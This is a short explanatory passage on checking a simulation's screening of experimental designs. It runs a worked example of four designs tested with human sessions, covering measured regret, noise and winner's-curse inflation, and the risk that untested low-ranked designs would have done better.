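The low-ranked design tests the simulation's screening. If the designer tries only the finalists, the trial shows which finalist is best, but not whether the finalists are better than the rejected designs. Three designs chosen at random might have done just as well.

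Suppose the designer simulates 40 designs and then runs 12 human sessions for each of four.

| Design | Rank in simulation | Simulated score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 82 | 61 |
| B | 2 | 80 | 66 |
| C | 3 | 79 | 58 |
| D | 31 | 60 | 49 |

The designer should choose B. The regret is 66 − 61 = 5 points. All three finalists beat D by 9 to 17 points, which is some evidence that the screening worked. If D had scored 70, the regret would have been 9, and the designer would have had good reason to test more of the rejected designs.

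The measured regret is uncertain. If human scores vary between sessions with a standard deviation of 8, the difference between two designs has a standard error of 3.3 points, so B's lead over A could easily be chance. Small trials also tend to overstate regret, because chance usually inflates the best of several noisy scores. Four equally good designs would show an average measured regret of about 2.4 points, although the true regret is zero. The designer should report the 2.4 points next to the 5 points, or run new sessions of A and B to confirm the difference.

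The designer can also pair each human session with simulated ones that use the same values, and correct the human scores with the weighted formula. With 12 sessions per design, this is worth doing only if the correlation between human and simulated scores is above about 0.32. The designer can also use the human sessions to refit the simulated participants for the next project, but will then need other results to check the refitted simulation.

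The reported regret also doesn't cover the 36 designs that nobody tried with people, any of which might have beaten B. Testing one low-ranked design reveals little about the rest. If a fifth of the designs in the lower half were better than every finalist, a single random draw from that half would miss them 80% of the time. But if ten similar projects each tested one randomly drawn design from the lower half, the chance that all ten would miss would be only about 11%.
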